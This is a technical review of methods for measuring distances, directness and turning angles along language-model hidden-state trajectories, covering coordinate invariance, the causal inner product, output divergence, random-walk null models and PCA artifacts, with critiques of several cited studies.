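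| State | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = (0, 1) | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Y = (20, 1) | 86.0% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Z = (0, −1) | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |

X and Y are 20 apart but give nearly the same prediction, while X and Z are only 2 apart and give opposite predictions. The first coordinate barely affects the prediction because it adds almost the same amount to every logit, and softmax cancels any amount added equally to all logits.

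Dividing the first coordinate of every state by 20 and multiplying the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by 20 leaves all the logits unchanged, but it moves Y to (1, 1), only 1 away from X. The nearest neighbour of X changes from Z to Y, and the cosine between X and Y rises from 0.05 to 0.71.

The same trick works for any invertible matrix $D$ if a linear layer $W$ reads the state:

$$h' = Dh, \qquad W' = WD^{-1}, \qquad W'h' = Wh$$

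Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied such changes to two small image classifiers. In the one that recognises handwritten digits, cosines changed by 0.13 on average and predictions did not change. The old and new sets of ten nearest neighbours had an overlap of 0.72, measured as shared members divided by all distinct members. With that overlap, the sets share about 8.4 members, so about 16% of the neighbours changed, although Cain interprets the result as a 28% change. In the other classifier, a stronger distortion gave 37% of the images a new nearest neighbour.

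*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) makes the same argument about the last step of a language model. The training objective depends on the final states and unembedding vectors only through the output probabilities, so it does not determine a unique way to measure angles.

### How far normalization and training fix the coordinates

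A transformer's normalization layers block most of these changes. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a state by the root mean square of its coordinates. It turns Y = (20, 1) into (1.41, 0.07) but leaves the rescaled version, (1, 1), unchanged. Rescaling changes the divisor by a different factor for each state, so no fixed change to the later weights can compensate for it.

The whole residual stream can still be rotated without changing the model's output, once the learned scaling factors have been moved into the next layer's weights. Multiplying the stream by a single number also preserves the output. But neither operation changes any cosine or ratio of distances, so Cain's argument does not fully apply to the residual stream. Cain lists normalization layers and residual pathways as untested.

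Models such as GPT-2 and Pythia use an older normalization that first subtracts the average of a state's coordinates, so no block receives that average. Stretching the stream along the direction in which all coordinates increase equally would still change distances but not the output.

The choice of coordinates matters more inside an attention head. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a head uses queries and keys only through their dot products. An invertible change to the queries, with a compensating change to the keys, leaves those products unchanged but can change the cosine between two keys. Rotary position encoding, which most current models use, allows fewer such changes, but some of those still alter the cosines. None of these changes affects the residual stream.

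Training also favours some coordinates. Adam scales each weight's step by the size of that weight's own recent gradients, so a rotated copy of a network would train differently even though it computes the same outputs before training. This may help explain why extreme values often occur in single coordinates.

These replies justify treating angles in the residual stream as facts about a particular model, but they do not show that a difference of 1 affects the output equally in every direction. Removing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions, which is evidence against it. Yao and colleagues add that a geometric claim about anything broader than one trained model has to hold across training runs.

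Distances between outputs are more consistent across models than distances between hidden states. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, ranked pairs of contexts by distance in each of ten models. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.88 when distance was measured between predictions and 0.62 when it was measured between middle-layer states. Some of this agreement is expected because all the models learned to predict similar text.

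### Applying the model's own normalization

The simplest way to include the model's use of a state is to apply the final normalization before comparing. The analyst divides the state by its root mean square and multiplies each dimension by its learned gain $g_i$:

$$\tilde h_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_k h_k^2}}$$

For a state from the last layer, the result is exactly the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies. The gain can reduce a rogue dimension's influence on the distance, since a dimension with a gain of 0.01 needs a difference 100 times as large to contribute as much as one with a gain of 1.

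However, the size of a gain is meaningful only relative to the matching column of the unembedding matrix. Doubling the gain and halving the column changes the distances but not the predictions. This is impossible only in models that reuse the unembedding vectors as input vectors. The method also counts differences that don't affect the unembedding matrix's output, such as most of the gap between X and Y.

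The final normalization is the wrong one for a middle-layer state, because the next block has its own gains. Applying the final gains treats all the remaining layers as if they added nothing. The next block's normalization is more faithful, but its gains are still arbitrary.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch instead choose a geometry in which independent concepts are perpendicular. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The derivation has three steps:

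- Represent a concept by the typical difference between paired unembedding vectors, such as "queen" minus "king".
- Assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated.
- Find an inner product that makes separable concepts perpendicular under this assumption.

If $\gamma$ is the unembedding vector of a random vocabulary word, the result is

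$$\langle \gamma_1, \gamma_2\rangle_C = \gamma_1^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma_2$$

The assumption leaves one positive number per dimension undetermined in this formula, and Park, Choe and Veitch set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so.

The inverse covariance applies to unembedding vectors. Hidden states need the opposite transformation, $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{1/2}$, because any change to the unembedding vectors requires the inverse change to the states. The squared distance between hidden states $a$ and $b$ is then

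$$d_C(a,b)^2 = (a-b)^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,(a-b)$$

Moving from $a$ to $b$ changes every token's logit, and $d_C$ is the standard deviation of those changes across the vocabulary. It is 0.19 for X and Y and 3.27 for X and Z. No compensated change of coordinates can alter these values.

The main weakness of this measure is that it counts every token in the vocabulary equally, including the thousands that have almost no chance of coming next. It also assumes that the unembedding matrix is applied directly to the state. Park, Choe and Veitch say they do not address intermediate layers.

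In LLaMA-2-7B, most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the ordinary Euclidean inner product too. Park, Choe and Veitch suggest this may be a by-product of initialization or training. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product reflected the relations between concepts, but the Euclidean one did not. Euclidean geometry that is adequate in one model may therefore be misleading in another.

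### Divergence between predictions

The most direct method compares the predictions themselves. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that closeness between states should reflect closeness between the probability distributions they produce. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

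It is zero only if the predictions are identical, but swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result, so it is not a true distance. Picozzi uses the Fisher–Rao distance, $2\arccos\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$, which is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality.

For two nearby states, the KL divergence has a local form:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top J^\top\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\bigr)J\,\delta$$

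- $\delta$ is the difference between the two hidden states.
- $J$, the Jacobian, has one row per output token and one column per hidden dimension. Each entry is the rate at which a logit changes with a coordinate, so $J\delta$ lists the approximate change in every logit.
- $p$ is the column of next-token probabilities at the first state. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has these probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $pp^\top$ has the product $p_ip_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$.
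- The symbol $\top$ swaps rows and columns.

If $x = J\delta$ is the vector of logit changes, the formula becomes $\frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_i p_i x_i^2 - (\sum_i p_i x_i)^2\right]$, which is half the variance of those changes, weighted by each token's probability. If every token is equally likely and $J$ is the unembedding matrix, this is exactly half of $d_C^2$, so the causal inner product measures output change from a uniform next-token distribution.

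In the toy model, $J$ is the table of unembedding vectors. Moving from X to Y changes the logits by 20, 20 and 20.4. Only the extra 0.4 for "no" changes the probabilities. Since "no" has a probability of 1.6%, the variance of the logit change is $0.4^2 \times 0.016 \times 0.984 \approx 0.0025$.

| Measure | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 20 | 2 |
| Causal distance | 0.19 | 3.27 |
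| KL divergence, local form | 0.0012 | 1.27 |
| KL divergence, exact | 0.0014 | 3.40 |

The local form works for X and Y but gives barely a third of the true divergence for X and Z, because it uses only the variance at X. Halfway from X to Z, the three tokens are equally likely and the variance is 10.7, compared with 2.5 at X. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) derives an exact version that combines the variances at all the predictions along the line between the two states.

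For small changes to a state, the formula is accurate even in the middle of a network. Picozzi made such changes at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the depth of 11 models. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. *FishBack* (2026) uses the same formula to steer models with small changes to their states. The steps of a token path are usually much larger, so an analyst should calculate the exact divergence instead.

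The midpoint of a straight line between two final states does not generally give the average of their predictions. Park, Nief and colleagues found that it favours tokens that are likely under both predictions and suppresses those that are likely under only one, whereas averaging the predictions keeps both kinds of token.

### What next-token predictions leave out

The exact divergence between two tokens is the same at every layer, because a token's state at any layer leads to the same final prediction at its own position. The method therefore gives one path per text. To study a particular layer, the analyst can insert one token's state at another's position and run the remaining layers. The result then also depends on the new context, and the model may never produce that combination of state and context.

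A bigger problem is that later tokens also use a middle-layer state through attention. Suppose one text has "The flight leaves on Tuesday" and another has "Friday" instead. The model may predict a full stop after either day, so the divergence would be almost zero even though the two states carry different information. If the model later has to name the day, attention has to retrieve it from that earlier position. Start tokens are an extreme case, because their massive activations matter mainly through their effect on later positions.

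Yao and colleagues offer a partial remedy for attention keys. They take the average of $qq^\top$ over the queries $q$ that a head actually uses, call it $\Omega$, and use it to weight the difference $e$ between two keys:

$$\text{squared distance} = e^\top \Omega\, e$$

This is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, and it does not depend on the head's coordinates. It covers only where a head attends, not the information it takes from those positions. A fuller test would swap one state for the other and compare the predictions at all later tokens, but that requires a new run for every pair, and the result depends on the text that follows.

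Output divergence also shrinks when the model is confident. Suppose the logit of a token with probability $p$ rises by a small amount $\epsilon$ relative to all the others. The local divergence is $\tfrac12\epsilon^2p(1-p)$, which is about 250 times smaller at a probability of 99.9% than at 50%. A path can therefore seem to barely move in the middle of a predictable phrase while its hidden states change considerably.

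### Evidence on the unembedding covariance

Studies of language support the causal inner product to some extent. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined the 28 pairwise contrasts between eight Germanic and Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages.

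Near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence on their own, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of only about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that perpendicular concepts are expected in spaces this large, and a post with the same title reports that random, untrained unembedding vectors show the same geometry after whitening. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rely on the pattern of exceptions, which is better evidence. But their contrasts come from unembedding vectors, so the result provides little evidence about distances between hidden states.

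The main result against whitening comes from *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026), which tested whether whitening helps transfer concept directions from one language to another in 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening with the unembedding covariance beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons. A fake covariance with the same variances but random directions beat the rotation in 51.0%, and the difference was not significant ($p = 0.95$).

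Acharya and colleagues attribute any benefit to the damping of high-variance directions, but a win rate of 50% suggests there was no benefit. The test applied the inverse square root of the covariance to hidden-state vectors, whereas Park, Choe and Veitch derive the square root. It also added 0.1 to every variance, so whitening would have little effect in a model whose unembedding variances are much smaller. The result is therefore good evidence against this procedure but weak evidence against the causal inner product.

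The same study found that concept directions in hidden states lie mostly where the unembedding vectors vary little. This held in all 17 models, and in 13 it was stronger than for random directions. Differences between unembedding vectors showed the opposite pattern in the four models tested. This contrast fits the causal inner product, which multiplies an unembedding direction by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ to convert it into a hidden-state direction, and so enlarges its low-variance parts.

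Acharya and colleagues warn that PCA may therefore miss concepts. This does not directly follow for trajectory plots, because their PCA ranks directions by how much the hidden states vary, and hidden states can vary a lot along a direction in which unembedding vectors vary little.

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, used the square root, as the derivation requires. In LLaMA-2 chat models, they obtained nearly the same concept directions with and without it, which they attributed to most of the unembedding matrix's singular values being similar in size. But their method uses the covariance only to weight the examples in an average, and such averages could agree even if the two geometries were very different.

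The unembedding covariance is still not a good default for middle-layer trajectories. Standardized distance is easier to justify there, with output divergence as a second measurement. If two states are far apart in standardized distance but have a small output divergence, the difference may be irrelevant to the model or may matter only to later tokens. Swapping the states and checking the later predictions can help distinguish these two cases.

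## Measuring length, directness and turning without being misled

To interpret a turning angle of 110° or a directness of 0.01, the analyst needs to know what values a path with no meaningful structure would produce. For the simplest such paths, a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate them. The calculations assume that the analyst has already excluded the flagged tokens, because a single one can change directness a hundredfold.

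### What unstructured paths give

Suppose every state is drawn independently from the same distribution, with variances that sum to $V$ across dimensions. The squared distance between any two states then averages $2V$, however many steps separate them. In high dimensions, most distances are close to $\sqrt{2V}$. A path of $N$ steps is therefore about $N\sqrt{2V}$ long and its ends are about $\sqrt{2V}$ apart, so its directness is about $1/N$.

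If the states on a path are drawn independently from the same distribution, the average turning angle is 120°. Three successive states form a triangle, and the turning angle is 180° minus the triangle's angle at the middle state. The triangle's angles add up to 180°, and each averages 60° because the order of independent states is arbitrary. This holds in any number of dimensions, however stretched the distribution is. A dominant dimension changes only the spread of the turning angles. If it holds nearly all the variance, about two-thirds of them lie near 180° and the rest near 0°, a split that is visible in a histogram but not in the average.

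A random walk has independent steps rather than independent states. Successive steps are perpendicular on average, so the average turning angle is 90°. The squared step lengths add up, so after $N$ steps the ends are about $\sqrt N$ step lengths apart and the directness is about $N^{-1/2}$.

A first-order autoregressive path lies between these two cases. Each state, measured from the mean state, is a fraction $\varphi$ of the previous one plus new random noise:

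$$h_t = \varphi h_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varphi$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between neighbouring states. States $k$ tokens apart have an average squared distance of $2V(1-\varphi^k)$, so a squared step averages $2V(1-\varphi)$. The dot product of two successive steps averages $-V(1-\varphi)^2$. Dividing the second by the first gives the cosine of the turning angle:

$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1-\varphi}{2}, \qquad \text{directness} \approx \frac1N\sqrt{\frac{1-\varphi^N}{1-\varphi}}$$

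*The human language processing system straightens natural speech* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same angle, which falls from 120° to its minimum of 90° as $\varphi$ rises from 0 to 1.

Ecologists face similar problems with animal tracks. They have long used the correlated random walk, in which each step tends to continue in the direction of the last, as a null model for an animal's search (Benhamou, 2018, *Mean squared displacement and sinuosity of three-dimensional random search movements*). If the angle between successive steps has an average cosine of $c$, and this correlation is multiplied by $c$ with each further step, the directness of a long path of $N$ steps is about $\sqrt{(1+c)/((1-c)N)}$. Directness therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, just as it does in an ordinary random walk.

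The table gives values for paths of 100 and 10,000 steps, first with every token and then with every tenth.

| Path | Turning angle | Angle, every tenth | Directness, $N=100$ | Every tenth | Directness, $N=10{,}000$ | Every tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent states | 120° | 120° | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Autoregressive, $\varphi=0.9$ | 93° | 109° | 0.032 | 0.12 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
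| Autoregressive, $\varphi=0.99$ | 90° | 93° | 0.080 | 0.26 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Random walk | 90° | 90° | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| Correlated random walk, $c=0.5$ | 60° | 86° | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.017 | 0.034 |

Directness declines as a path gets longer, and length alone can change it by a factor of 10 to 100. *Quantification of cell migration* (2023) describes the same decline in the tracks of living cells. No single power of the number of steps $N$ corrects for it, because the path with $\varphi=0.99$ resembles a random walk over 100 steps, but over 10,000 steps it is only a tenth as direct as a random walk.

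Sampling every tenth token raises directness in every row and hides most of the persistence in the last row. Xu and colleagues found that slower sampling also increased turning angles in WavLM, a speech model. Values from studies with different sampling intervals are therefore not comparable.

Total path length grows with the number of tokens, so the average step is more informative. For an autoregressive path, the root-mean-square step divided by $\sqrt{2V}$ is $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$, where $V$ is the total variance of the states and $\varphi$ is the correlation between neighbouring states. Shorter steps can therefore simply mean that neighbouring states are more alike.

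The dimensions of real hidden states differ in $\varphi$, and each affects the average cosine in proportion to its share of the squared step length. Suppose one dimension with independent values ($\varphi=0$) supplies half of the squared step length, and all the others have $\varphi=0.8$. The combined cosine is −0.3, or 107°. Without that dimension it is −0.1, or 96°. The turning angle can therefore fall from one layer to the next just because such a dimension supplies less of the squared step length.

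### Length correction in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write longer answers to harder problems, and the extra length alone lowers directness. Gjølbye and colleagues tried to remove this effect. They compared six reasoning models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families with matched instruction-tuned models. Two of the six share a baseline, so the study covers 11 models.

Each model answered 1,500 problems five times: 500 in competitive programming, 500 in mathematics and 500 in Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions. To estimate difficulty, the group used results from 32 models and a Rasch model, in which the probability that model $j$ solves problem $i$ is

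$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the problem's difficulty. These difficulties agreed moderately with existing labels such as contest ratings (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.56).

The group recorded every tenth state at five layers, up to the point where the final answer begins. For each model and layer, it then fitted a line to the average directness $\bar D_i$ and average number of tokens $\bar N_i$ for each problem:

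$$\bar D_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log \bar N_i + e_i$$

The residual $e_i$ is the part of directness that the line does not account for. In programming, the median rank correlation between directness and difficulty in the reasoning models was −0.73 before the correction. Using the residual instead changed it to +0.41, so harder problems now had more direct paths. The corrected medians were:

| Domain | Reasoning models | Baselines |
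|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Gjølbye and colleagues report that the correlation reverses sign in all three domains, but in mathematics the corrected correlation is close to zero for reasoning models and still negative for the baselines. In satisfiability, the baselines show nearly the same effect, so reasoning training does not explain it.

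Programming therefore provides the main evidence for a difference between the two kinds of model. The difference appears at all five layers, within the first 10% of the reasoning, and among both correct and incorrect answers. Better encoding of difficulty alone does not explain it, because linear probes predicted difficulty no better from the reasoning models' last prompt token than from the other models'. In labels from three language models, the effect was associated with changes of strategy and expressions of uncertainty, but the labels and the paths come from the same text, so this does not establish a cause.

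### What the correction leaves open

The group measured the rank agreement between the main correction and three others. Replacing $\log N$ with $N^{-1/2}$ gave 0.96, fitting $\log D$ to $\log N$ gave −0.003, and comparing answers within bins of similar length gave −0.62.

The log-log fit is the easiest to justify from the baselines because it describes both $1/N$ and $N^{-1/2}$ exactly, with slopes of −1 and −1/2, while a straight line in $\log N$ describes neither. Suppose three answers of 1,000, 3,162 and 10,000 tokens are random walks sampled at every tenth token, so their directness is 0.100, 0.056 and 0.032. After the main correction, the middle answer appears less direct than expected and the other two more direct, although all three have the same structure. The group found little remaining rank correlation between corrected directness and length, but a rank correlation can miss this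 U-shaped error.

Gjølbye and colleagues state that the gap between reasoning models and baselines in programming remains under all four corrections, though its size varies. That claim is hard to reconcile with the agreement figures if those figures describe the programming results. If all six reasoning models ranked above all five baselines under two corrections, the rank agreement between those corrections could not be below 0.5.

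The paper's second measure, the standard deviation of Menger curvature along a path, is less sensitive to the choice of correction. In programming, its median correlation with difficulty was −0.52 for reasoning models, so paths tended to bend more evenly on harder problems. But the medians ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four corrections, and the measure still depended moderately on length after the main correction.

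Averaging over runs before correcting for length also introduces a bias. Suppose one problem gets two random-walk answers of 10,000 tokens each, and another gets one of 2,000 and one of 18,000. Both pairs average 10,000 tokens, but with states sampled every tenth token, the first pair has an average directness of 0.032 and the second 0.047, because the short answer raises the average more than the long one lowers it. If answer lengths vary more on hard problems, those problems will look more direct even after the correction. Correcting each run before averaging would avoid this.

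Answer length is also partly a result of how the model reasons. An easy problem may get a long answer because the model went in circles, while a hard problem may need that many tokens. Comparing them at equal length can make the hard problem's path look more direct because it is unusual for an easy problem to get such a long answer. Regression on length cannot distinguish this from a real effect of difficulty. The paper's check with shuffled difficulties cannot either, because shuffling also breaks the link between difficulty and length.

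A simpler approach is to measure directness in windows of fixed length, such as 200 tokens, and average the windows in each answer. This removes the arithmetic effect of length without assuming a curve. The analyst should still compare windows at similar positions, since a long answer has more windows from late in the reasoning.

### Do models straighten sentences?

The best-known claim about turning angles comes from Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*. They took the idea from vision research, which suggests that the brain turns a jagged sequence of images into a straighter path so it can predict the next state by extending the line. They averaged the turning angles of token paths for 8,408 sentences in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL.

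The average angle fell by roughly 10° between the first layer and the middle layers, but not in an untrained copy of the model. The fall was larger in larger models and in models trained on more text, up to 100 million words. Sentences with more predictable words had slightly straighter paths in the middle layers. The model's own continuations, generated by always choosing the most likely token, had straighter paths than the human originals.

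The comparison with the untrained model rules out architecture alone as the cause. But the angles fell from about 120° to about 110°, so the paths bent more than a random walk even in the straightest layers. An autoregressive path would show the same fall if $\varphi$ rose from 0 to 0.32.

Angles this large also make extending the line a poor way to predict the next state. If steps have equal length, the squared error of repeating the last step is $2(1-\cos\theta)$ times the error of predicting no movement. At 110° the ratio is 2.7, and repeating the step beats predicting no movement only below 60°. The model might still extend a line within a few directions that contribute little to the overall angle, but the average over all dimensions wouldn't show this.

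Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge two explanations for straight paths. Training to predict words may favour them directly, or it may favour context that changes slowly, which makes neighbouring states more alike.

### Telling straightness from correlation

Let $D_k$ be the average squared distance between states $k$ tokens apart. If steps have similar lengths, the average turning angle depends only on the first two of these distances:

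$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{D_2}{2D_1}-1$$

Paths with very different long-range behaviour can therefore have the same angle.

| Path | Turning angle | $D_2/D_1$ | $D_{10}/D_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent states | 120° | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed topic plus independent noise | 120° | 1 | 1 |
| Autoregressive, $\varphi=0.3$ | 110° | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Steady drift plus independent noise | 110° | 1.3 | 10.9 |
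| Random walk | 90° | 2 | 10 |
| Straight line | 0° | 4 | 100 |

The second row shows that correlation alone need not reduce the angle. All states of a sentence can share a large component for its topic, but a fixed component cancels out of every step. The third and fourth rows have the same angle, but only the drifting path keeps moving in one direction, a difference that is easy to see over ten tokens.

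In a related comparison, Xu and colleagues found that turning angles measured directly in WavLM fell by about 40° across the trained model's layers and hardly at all in an untrained copy. The angles implied by $\varphi$ also fell, but by less, which suggests that first-order correlation doesn't account for the whole effect in that model. The gap is not conclusive, however, because they gave every dimension equal weight when averaging $\varphi$, while the measured angle gives more weight to dimensions with large steps.

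Their brain recordings are weaker evidence of straightening. Directly measured angles showed no trend from lower to higher language areas. The trend appeared only in angles calculated from $\varphi$, which re-express the correlation between successive responses.

### What shuffled text rules out

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, repeated the sentence experiment on 600 passages in Gemma-2-27B. As a control, they shuffled the tokens within each passage. The fall in turning angle was largest at layers 15 to 25 for normal text, and much smaller for shuffled text.

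The shuffling control rules out an explanation based only on which tokens a passage contains. It doesn't separate straightness from correlation between neighbouring states, because shuffling removes both the order that might produce a straight path and the slowly changing context that makes neighbouring states similar.

A second experiment in the paper suggests that correlation is the explanation. The researchers assigned 36 words to the points of a six-by-six grid and gave the model sequences produced by random walks between neighbouring points. With more context, the model learned which words were neighbours, and the turning angles in the middle layers fell. But a random walk does not keep its direction, so there was no straight path to represent. If the model simply placed neighbouring words closer together, the angle would still fall from 120° towards 90°.

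Hosseini and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between straightening and the scores for valid next words, but they computed it from averages at only five context lengths. They also present Menger curvature as a complementary measure. Because they first scaled every step to length 1, this curvature equals $2\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the turning angle, so it adds no information beyond the angle itself.

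In question-and-answer tasks, more examples straightened the hidden-state path through the repeated formatting between question and answer, but not through the answers. In a set of riddles, the path through the answers became less straight. The model can therefore answer correctly without a straighter path, which Hosseini and colleagues take as evidence that straightening is not a universal mechanism.

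### Turning angles and the model's uncertainty

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested whether bends in the path correlate with uncertainty about the next token. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, they compared the average of three recent turning angles with the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of uncertainty that is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. The correlation peaked at about 0.15 in the middle layers, where the angles accounted for about 2% of the variance in entropy. Step length and vector norm were weaker predictors at those layers.

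The group then shifted individual states by a fifth of the next step's length. Shifts within the plane of the last two steps changed the angle and the entropy together, while shifts in random directions did not, even after the group adjusted for how much the angle changed. This shows that the directions of recent steps matter to the prediction, but it does not isolate the effect of the angle, because a shift along the last step also changes the state's distance from the previous one.

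King and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on the average turning angle at layers 7 and 8. The models became slightly more confident, as measured by lower entropy, but their prediction error on new text stayed about the same. Training could also have lowered the penalty by making neighbouring states more alike, so this experiment doesn't settle the question either.

### Two results that need a different baseline

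*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* reports a layer-6 score of 0.44, which is below the 0.5 expected from independent states, though far above the paper's baseline of 0.029 for random directions. The score is the absolute cosine between a line fitted to the previous three states and the step to the current one. The line and the step both depend on the state just before the current one, with opposite signs, so independent states would give a cosine of −0.5. When the line is fitted to five previous states, the expected score is 0.45, and the paper reports 0.39. One step later, the score drops to 0.10, mostly because that step shares no state with the fit.

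A few dominant dimensions could produce the final layer's steady score of 0.54 even without a persistent direction. The score ignores whether a step goes forwards or backwards, so random directions in three dimensions average 0.5.

Sentence boundaries raise a similar problem. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* reports that the step between tokens is longest just after the sentence-final word, where the path appears to straighten. Suppose the states are independent, but the first state of the next sentence lies twice as far from the mean as the others. The step to that state would be 58% longer than usual, and the turning angle at the final word would drop from 120° to 108°, which could be mistaken for straightening. The angle at the next word would rise to 143°, so plotting each word's turning angle and distance from the mean would test whether a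 distant state explains the result.

### A direct test of persistence

To test for straightening, the analyst can predict the next state on new texts, first from the current state alone and then from the current state and the last step (the current state minus the previous one). In a first-order autoregressive path, adding the last step doesn't improve the prediction. If states consist of a slowly changing part plus independent noise, it does, but with a negative coefficient, because part of the last step is noise that the next step tends to undo. A positive coefficient means the path tends to continue in the same direction.

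The analyst should run this test at each layer, with dimensions standardized on a separate corpus, and plot $D_k$ for at least the first ten values of $k$. Finding the cause of straightening requires a different experiment. Hosseini and Fedorenko propose training models on artificial data where the next token depends on either short or long contexts. If straightening appears only with long contexts, slowly changing context is the better explanation.

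## Reading PCA plots: smooth curves and loops from random paths

A random walk looks jagged and aimless in two or three dimensions, but in a few hundred dimensions, a plot of its first two principal components shows a smooth arch that makes the walk look directed. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* demonstrates this with plots of random walks that differ only in their number of dimensions. A walk in 5 dimensions still looks random, 250 points of a walk in 25 dimensions already look more orderly than expected, and in 500 dimensions the path moves steadily from left to right.

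### Why a random walk turns into cosines

The mathematics comes from a study of neural network training. Researchers had been plotting a network's weights during training on their first two principal components, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, asked what the same plot would show for pure noise. Their walk starts at the origin and adds an independent random step each time:

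$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

Each position is therefore the sum of all the steps so far. In very many dimensions, the square-root rule behind the directness of a random walk holds for almost every pair of points, not just on average. With steps of length 1, positions $s$ and $t$ lie about $\sqrt{|s-t|}$ apart. All such walks therefore have nearly the same distances between their points, and so nearly the same shape apart from a rotation. Rotating the points does not change their PCA plot, so the plots of all these walks look nearly the same.

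To find that picture, take the table of dot products between the $n$ positions, after subtracting their mean. The path's coordinate on each principal component, listed over time, is an eigenvector of this table, meaning a sequence that the table only rescales. The table comes from summing the steps, once for each of the two positions in a dot product. Its inverse undoes both sums by taking differences twice, which turns a sequence $u_t$ into $-u_{t-1}+2u_t-u_{t+1}$. A cosine keeps its form under this operation:

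$$-\cos\omega(t-1) + 2\cos\omega t - \cos\omega(t+1) = 2(1-\cos\omega)\cos\omega t$$

Only cosines with a whole number of half-waves fit the two ends of the path, so $\omega = \pi k/n$ for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Inverting again gives the variance along component $k$:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\left(1-\cos\frac{\pi k}{n}\right)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The variances fall as $1/k^2$. Since $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, component $k$ holds the share

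$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The first component therefore holds 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first two together hold 76% (the paper rounds this up to about 80%), the first 12 hold 95% and the first 66 hold 99%. One intermediate formula in the paper's derivation divides by the variance before centring, which would leave the first component with only 20%, but the final formula is right. *PCA of High Dimensional Trajectory* (2022) gives the correct total variance, $(n^2-1)/6$.

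Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The variances matched the formula closely except in the smallest components, and the predicted and simulated curves mostly differed by less than the width of the plotted line. When they repeated the test in 1,000 dimensions with noise that was stronger in some directions than others, the curves were rougher but had the same shapes.

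### How cosines make arches and loops

A figure drawn by plotting one cosine against another is called a Lissajous curve. The path's coordinate on component $k$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2n}}{\pi k}\cos\frac{\pi k t}{n}$$

If $x$ is the first coordinate and $y$ the second, both divided by the height of the first cosine, the identity $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$ gives $y = x^2 - \tfrac12$, so the plot of the first two components is a parabola. It may open upwards or downwards because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The plot of the first and third components is an S-shaped curve.

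Plotted against each other, the second and third components form a loop. In a walk of 1,000 steps, the curve crosses itself at about steps 167 and 833, so the path seems to return to an earlier position. In the full space, those two positions are about 26 step lengths apart, compared with 32 between the start and the end. A researcher who read the crossing as a return to an earlier idea would be wrong, because the two positions are far apart and the steps are random.

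The plot also makes the walk look smoother than it is, because it leaves out the components that contain nearly all of the jitter. The parabola for this walk is about 42 step lengths long, while the full path is 1,000 step lengths long. A random step has no preferred direction, so every component holds an equal share of the total squared step length, about 0.1%. The two plotted components therefore keep 76% of the variance in position but only 0.2% of the squared movement from one token to the next.

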